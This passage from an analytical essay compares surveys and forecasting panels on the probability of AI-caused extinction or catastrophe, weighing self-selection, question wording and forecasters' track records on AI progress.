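The longer horizon only partly explains the smaller gap. The concerned group's final median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was more than 160 times the sceptics', but less than five times theirs for the wider set of outcomes by the same date. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI will kill nearly everyone this century. Several sceptics did not regard AI as safe, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

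The concerned group's median forecast was a 38% chance that by 2100 people would have powerful AI and very high well-being, compared with 13.5% among the sceptics. This counts against the idea that FRI had simply recruited pessimists, though the forecast is not a direct measure of pessimism.

Both groups thought it likely that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 88% in the concerned group and 90% among the sceptics. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, and three of the 11 sceptics said never. Sceptics argued that robots would lag behind software, that some important tasks would still need people, and that society might choose not to use powerful AI widely.

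Displacement by AI would not necessarily be a disaster. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether the displacement question would count a world where people defer to AI advisers that really represent their interests. The 405-year gap between the two dates may partly reflect different readings of the question.

Some of the disagreement came from how people approached the problem. One concerned participant explained that sceptics tend to list what must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply the probabilities, while concerned participants tend to list what must go right for it to survive. In an invented example, if extinction requires four steps with a 30% chance each, the risk is 0.8%. If survival requires three things to go right, with a 90% chance each, the risk is 27%. Both lists can look reasonable, even though the second estimate is more than thirty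 times the first.

The sceptics also expected the world to change slowly, and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group thought that past rates of change were a poor guide to something as new as advanced AI, and pointed out that the arrival of humans had often wiped out less intelligent species. Rosenberg and colleagues do not know why people differ, but suggest that professional training, personality and social incentives may contribute.

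### The influence of peers and personality

For each group, the most informative question with an answer by 2030 was whether people they already agreed with would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median XPT superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. If so, the median sceptic's estimate would rise to 1%. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would say their estimates of the risk had halved. If so, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%.

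Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question said they would not change their estimates at all if those researchers changed their views. The concerned group would give some weight to a change in superforecasters' views, but much less than to a change in the researchers' views.

FRI suggests that people may defer to their social or intellectual peers, or may assume that important new information must have come to light if people whose reasoning they trust have changed their minds. FRI thinks the second explanation is more likely but has not tested it.

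Self-selection is a bigger problem if experts defer to their peers, because ten experts from one network then provide much less evidence than ten who reached their views independently, and recruiting more from that network would not help much. Their agreement deserves more weight if they are responding to information, but they may still miss evidence that persuades people outside their circle.

FRI also noticed possible personality differences. The sceptics spent longer on each question, met deadlines more often and communicated more by email, so they may be more conscientious. Some early reviewers suggested that the concerned group might be more open to new experiences, the trait that one critic thought had drawn worried experts into the XPT. FRI did not report personality tests for either group. The difference in diligence could also be because FRI had picked the sceptics partly for the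 quality of their work in the XPT.

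## What other samples and resolved forecasts show

The follow-up study could not show what typical AI experts think, but other surveys have recruited AI experts in different ways. Some produced lower estimates than the XPT and some did not. However, few asked about the same outcome, and most people invited by email did not respond.

### Surveys of published researchers

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group with links to the AI safety community, wrote to every researcher it could reach who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. Of the 20,066 addresses, 18,459 worked. AI Impacts received answers from 2,778 people, which it counts as a response rate of 15%. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Respondents received $50.

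AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of three questions about extinction. The simplest was about the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median was also 5% for the version that added "within the next 100 years".

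The 5% isn't directly comparable with the XPT experts' 3%, because it also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of events. Even the question with a deadline runs to 2123 rather than 2100. In the *FAQ* on its methods, AI Impacts reports some evidence that literal extinction makes up only a small part of what respondents had in mind. Published researchers could therefore be either more or less worried about extinction than the XPT's experts. The survey does show that surveyors can get a single-digit estimate without recruiting through EA.

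The 85% who did not answer could still have changed the result. For the median of everyone AI Impacts reached to be as low as the superforecasters' 0.38%, 50% to 59% of the non-respondents would have to give 0.38% or less, depending on how many respondents did. A much smaller difference between respondents and non-respondents would bring the median slightly below 5%.

AI Impacts' best evidence against this kind of bias comes from respondents who had given "a little" or "very little" thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part because they feared extinction, and their median was also 5%. Only about 10% of respondents described the subject as a particular interest, so AI safety researchers cannot have made up much of the sample. However, guesses from people who have given a subject little thought are weak evidence about it.

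That check also misses people who stayed away because they disliked the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading them. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes his complaint that "as in previous years" many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. AI Impacts replies that most people cannot know the content in advance, but Dietterich evidently knew the earlier surveys. When AI Impacts later asked non-respondents why they hadn't taken part, two of the 12 who replied objected to the likely consequences of such research.

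Other differences in who responded had little effect or lowered the estimates of risk. Women were less likely to take part and expected less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of the population. People who had done their first degree in Asia were also less likely to take part, and those who did take part gave higher estimates of the chance of extinction or disempowerment.

Self-selection can have a large effect when people attend something because of its subject. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a nearly identical question, about three times the mean among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. The Harvard survey came more than two years later, so the audience had also seen much more AI progress.

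In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking researchers for probabilities at all, because they think it hides uncertainty and variety. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 randomly selected people who had written AI papers and offered no payment. They report a 7.6% response rate, which counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed 4,260 responses, 4.3% of the number invited.

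When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% of researchers named existential risk, and another 4% named problems of alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%. These answers suggest that extinction does not dominate most researchers' thinking, but they are consistent with a median estimate of 5%. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

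### Whether the worried experts know more

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) studied why some experts worry more than others about an AI catastrophe, whose probability is informally called "P(doom)". Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came through a fellowship programme that also funded the survey.

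Participants rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale. Field did not ask for a probability or set a date, so the results cannot be converted into an estimate comparable to the XPT's 3%. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. Average agreement that people overstate the risks, where 5 means strong agreement, was 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 among people in industry. The number of safety researchers in a sample can therefore make a large difference to how worried "AI experts" appear.

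Field found that the least concerned participants knew the least about safety research. About 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that had swayed one sceptic in FRI's follow-up. Familiarity with it correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate the risks, and so accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement. But safety researchers learn these terms at work, so the correlation could appear even if the arguments had never changed anyone's mind.

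Field also randomly assigned participants to read one of four short passages. Three were warnings about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance. Random assignment is the right way to separate learning from selection, but the reading took only a few minutes and there were only about 90 participants, so the result doesn't settle much. Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

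### FRI's expert panel

FRI now runs a larger and broader panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a "carefully chosen" group of 339 experts who make forecasts every month. *Wave 2* (LEAP, 2025) lists 277 expert respondents to the panel's second survey: 63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks.

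That is about 82% of the panel, a far higher response rate than the email surveys got. However, it measures how many panellists kept answering, not how many experts turned down a place. A three-year commitment to monthly forecasts about AI probably puts off people who find the subject silly or dull, much as the XPT did. The panel also has EA connections, since one member, Benjamin Todd, co-founded the EA careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

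In the ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked about an AI-related catastrophe with the same death toll as in the XPT's definition, so the catastrophe forecasts are easier to compare with the XPT's than the extinction forecasts are. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the panel's overall medians, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the medians for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

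| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The LEAP experts' median for 2100 is less than half the XPT AI experts' median and more than twice the superforecasters'. The 2030 figures are almost equal, but the LEAP forecast covers about four and a half years and the XPT forecast about eight, so the LEAP experts see more risk per year in the near term.

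A forecast of 5% for catastrophe is not directly comparable to one of 3% for extinction, because a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is much more likely than one that kills nearly everyone. The XPT's AI experts thought extinction was a quarter as likely as catastrophe, and the superforecasters thought it was a little under a fifth as likely. If the same ratios held for the LEAP experts, their estimate for extinction by 2100 would be around 1%.

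This is the best evidence that a broader sample would give a lower number, but self-selection is only one possible reason for the difference. More than half of the experts in the second wave were economists or think-tank researchers, whom the XPT's analysts might not have classed as AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the professions, but that finding comes from the early waves, before the experts were asked about catastrophe. The LEAP experts had also seen four more years of AI development and of governments' responses to it. Their median under rapid progress, 10%, is close to the XPT experts' 12%, so the two groups may differ partly in how fast they expect AI to advance.

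In September 2026, FRI launched a dashboard that takes the median forecast of four leading AI models. For the same kind of catastrophe, it gave 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The usual form of self-selection cannot affect these forecasts, because the models do not volunteer. But the models were trained on human writing and, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), search the web before answering. Their forecasts may well draw on the XPT's results, so the near match with its experts' 12% is not independent support. The individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

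### How the wording changes the answer

FRI also surveyed members of the public, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. These people had not signed up for months of debate about existential risk, yet their median was much closer to the AI experts' 3% than to the superforecasters' 0.38%. Evidently, people can arrive at an estimate of a few per cent without EA connections or unusual concern. Many people may give a number like this when asked for the percentage chance of something that seems unlikely but possible.

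A second survey made that explanation more plausible. FRI first showed people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then asked for the probability of extinction as "1 in X". The answers were lower by a factor of almost a million. A millionfold drop would turn 2% into 1 in 50 million. No plausible change in who took part in the XPT would move its median that far.

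FRI introduced the odds format and the examples together, so the result does not show which mattered more. People who have just read about lightning may give a tiny number because the examples suggest one, and the new answers are not necessarily more accurate. AI Impacts doubts that the effect applies to its own survey. It argues that someone who means 0.0001% but wants to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher estimates, when practice with small probabilities should have lowered them. These arguments are reasonable, but giving AI experts both versions would test the effect directly. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

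The wording of other questions does affect AI researchers' answers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked half their respondents for the year by which machines would have a given chance of beating humans at every task, and the other half for the chance by a given year. The 50% point was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 with the second. Their third extinction question asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control AI, yet its median was 10%, twice the median for all causes involving AI. The narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one, so the extra detail probably made it easier to imagine.

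The definition of the outcome matters as much as the format. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The University of Queensland (2026) reports that these experts consider 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes if nobody acts to reduce the risks over the next five years. These probabilities are far higher than LEAP's 0.3% by 2030, but the outcome is defined differently. A catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights, so a very costly cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone.

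### Accuracy on questions with known answers

Even if a representative sample gives a lower estimate, it still matters which group forecasts better. By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers, and superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on them. The Forecasting Research Institute found a gap of only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, but the typical individual was no more accurate than a simple forecast of no change or one that extended the current trend.

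On AI progress the experts did better, though neither group did well. These are the probabilities that each gave to what actually happened:

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
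| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Each result was two to four times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this greatly overstates their advantage because the questions are not independent. The same improvement in language models could have produced all four results.

The climate questions give another reason for caution. The median climate expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts were also less accurate about how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. Specialists may simply expect fast progress in their own technology, which was correct for AI but not for hydrogen.

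Events since then have mostly strengthened the case that forecasters underestimated AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with about 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a skilled person three hours 80% of the time, but it reached that level in April.

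The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 published researchers in a successor to its 2023 survey. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems, Navier–Stokes. So a properly drawn sample of AI researchers can be badly wrong about AI, even on a question much closer to their work than human extinction. Todd adds that forecasters were right to expect no large effects on economic output or employment by now, so they misjudged what AI could do more than how quickly it would change the world.

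### What short-run accuracy can say about 2100

Nobody can score the extinction forecasts in the ordinary way. The XPT's AI experts gave humanity a 99.98% chance of surviving until 2030 and the superforecasters gave it 99.9999%, so survival until then would be no basis for choosing between them. Even survival to 2100 would be only 1.03 times as likely on the superforecasters' estimate as on the experts'.

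Short-run questions are a substitute, and they bear on only part of the forecast. Suppose that only very advanced AI could cause extinction. The risk is then

P(extinction) = P(advanced AI by 2100) × P(extinction | advanced AI by 2100).

Results on benchmarks and mathematics are mainly evidence about how likely advanced AI is. If they raised that probability from 60% to 90%, the estimated risk would go up by half, whereas the gap between the two XPT groups is about eightfold. In FRI's follow-up, the concerned and sceptical groups both put the chance of AI outperforming humans at nearly all mental work by 2100 at around 90%, so most of their disagreement was about the risk if such AI is built.

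The speed of progress may also affect the second term. The LEAP experts put the probability of catastrophe by 2100 five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, and panellists explained that fast progress would leave society less time to adapt. By their reasoning, forecasters who learn that they underestimated AI progress should raise their estimates of the risk somewhat. FRI looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and found none whose answer would narrow the gap between its two groups by more than about one percentage point, though it did not test a run of surprises like the one since 2024.

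FRI found no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risk. With only 38 questions, luck accounts for part of each person's score, and participants' skill may not have varied much. Both would make a modest relationship hard to detect. The result is therefore a reason not to use the accuracy scores to favour either side, but it doesn't prove that skill is irrelevant.

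The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts only on long-range questions, which Karger and colleagues saw as a possible sign of confirmation bias. But someone who believes that AI will become dangerous only once it surpasses humans would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100, and could be right. These participants also tended to overestimate other people's concern, which is harder to explain without bias. One would expect this error from people who mostly discuss AI with others who share their concern, although the paper's result does not establish that as the cause.

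The next large batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher known for writing about the dangers of superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. A "yes" would be further evidence that the experts forecast the pace of AI better than the superforecasters, but it would not settle how likely such a system is to kill everyone.
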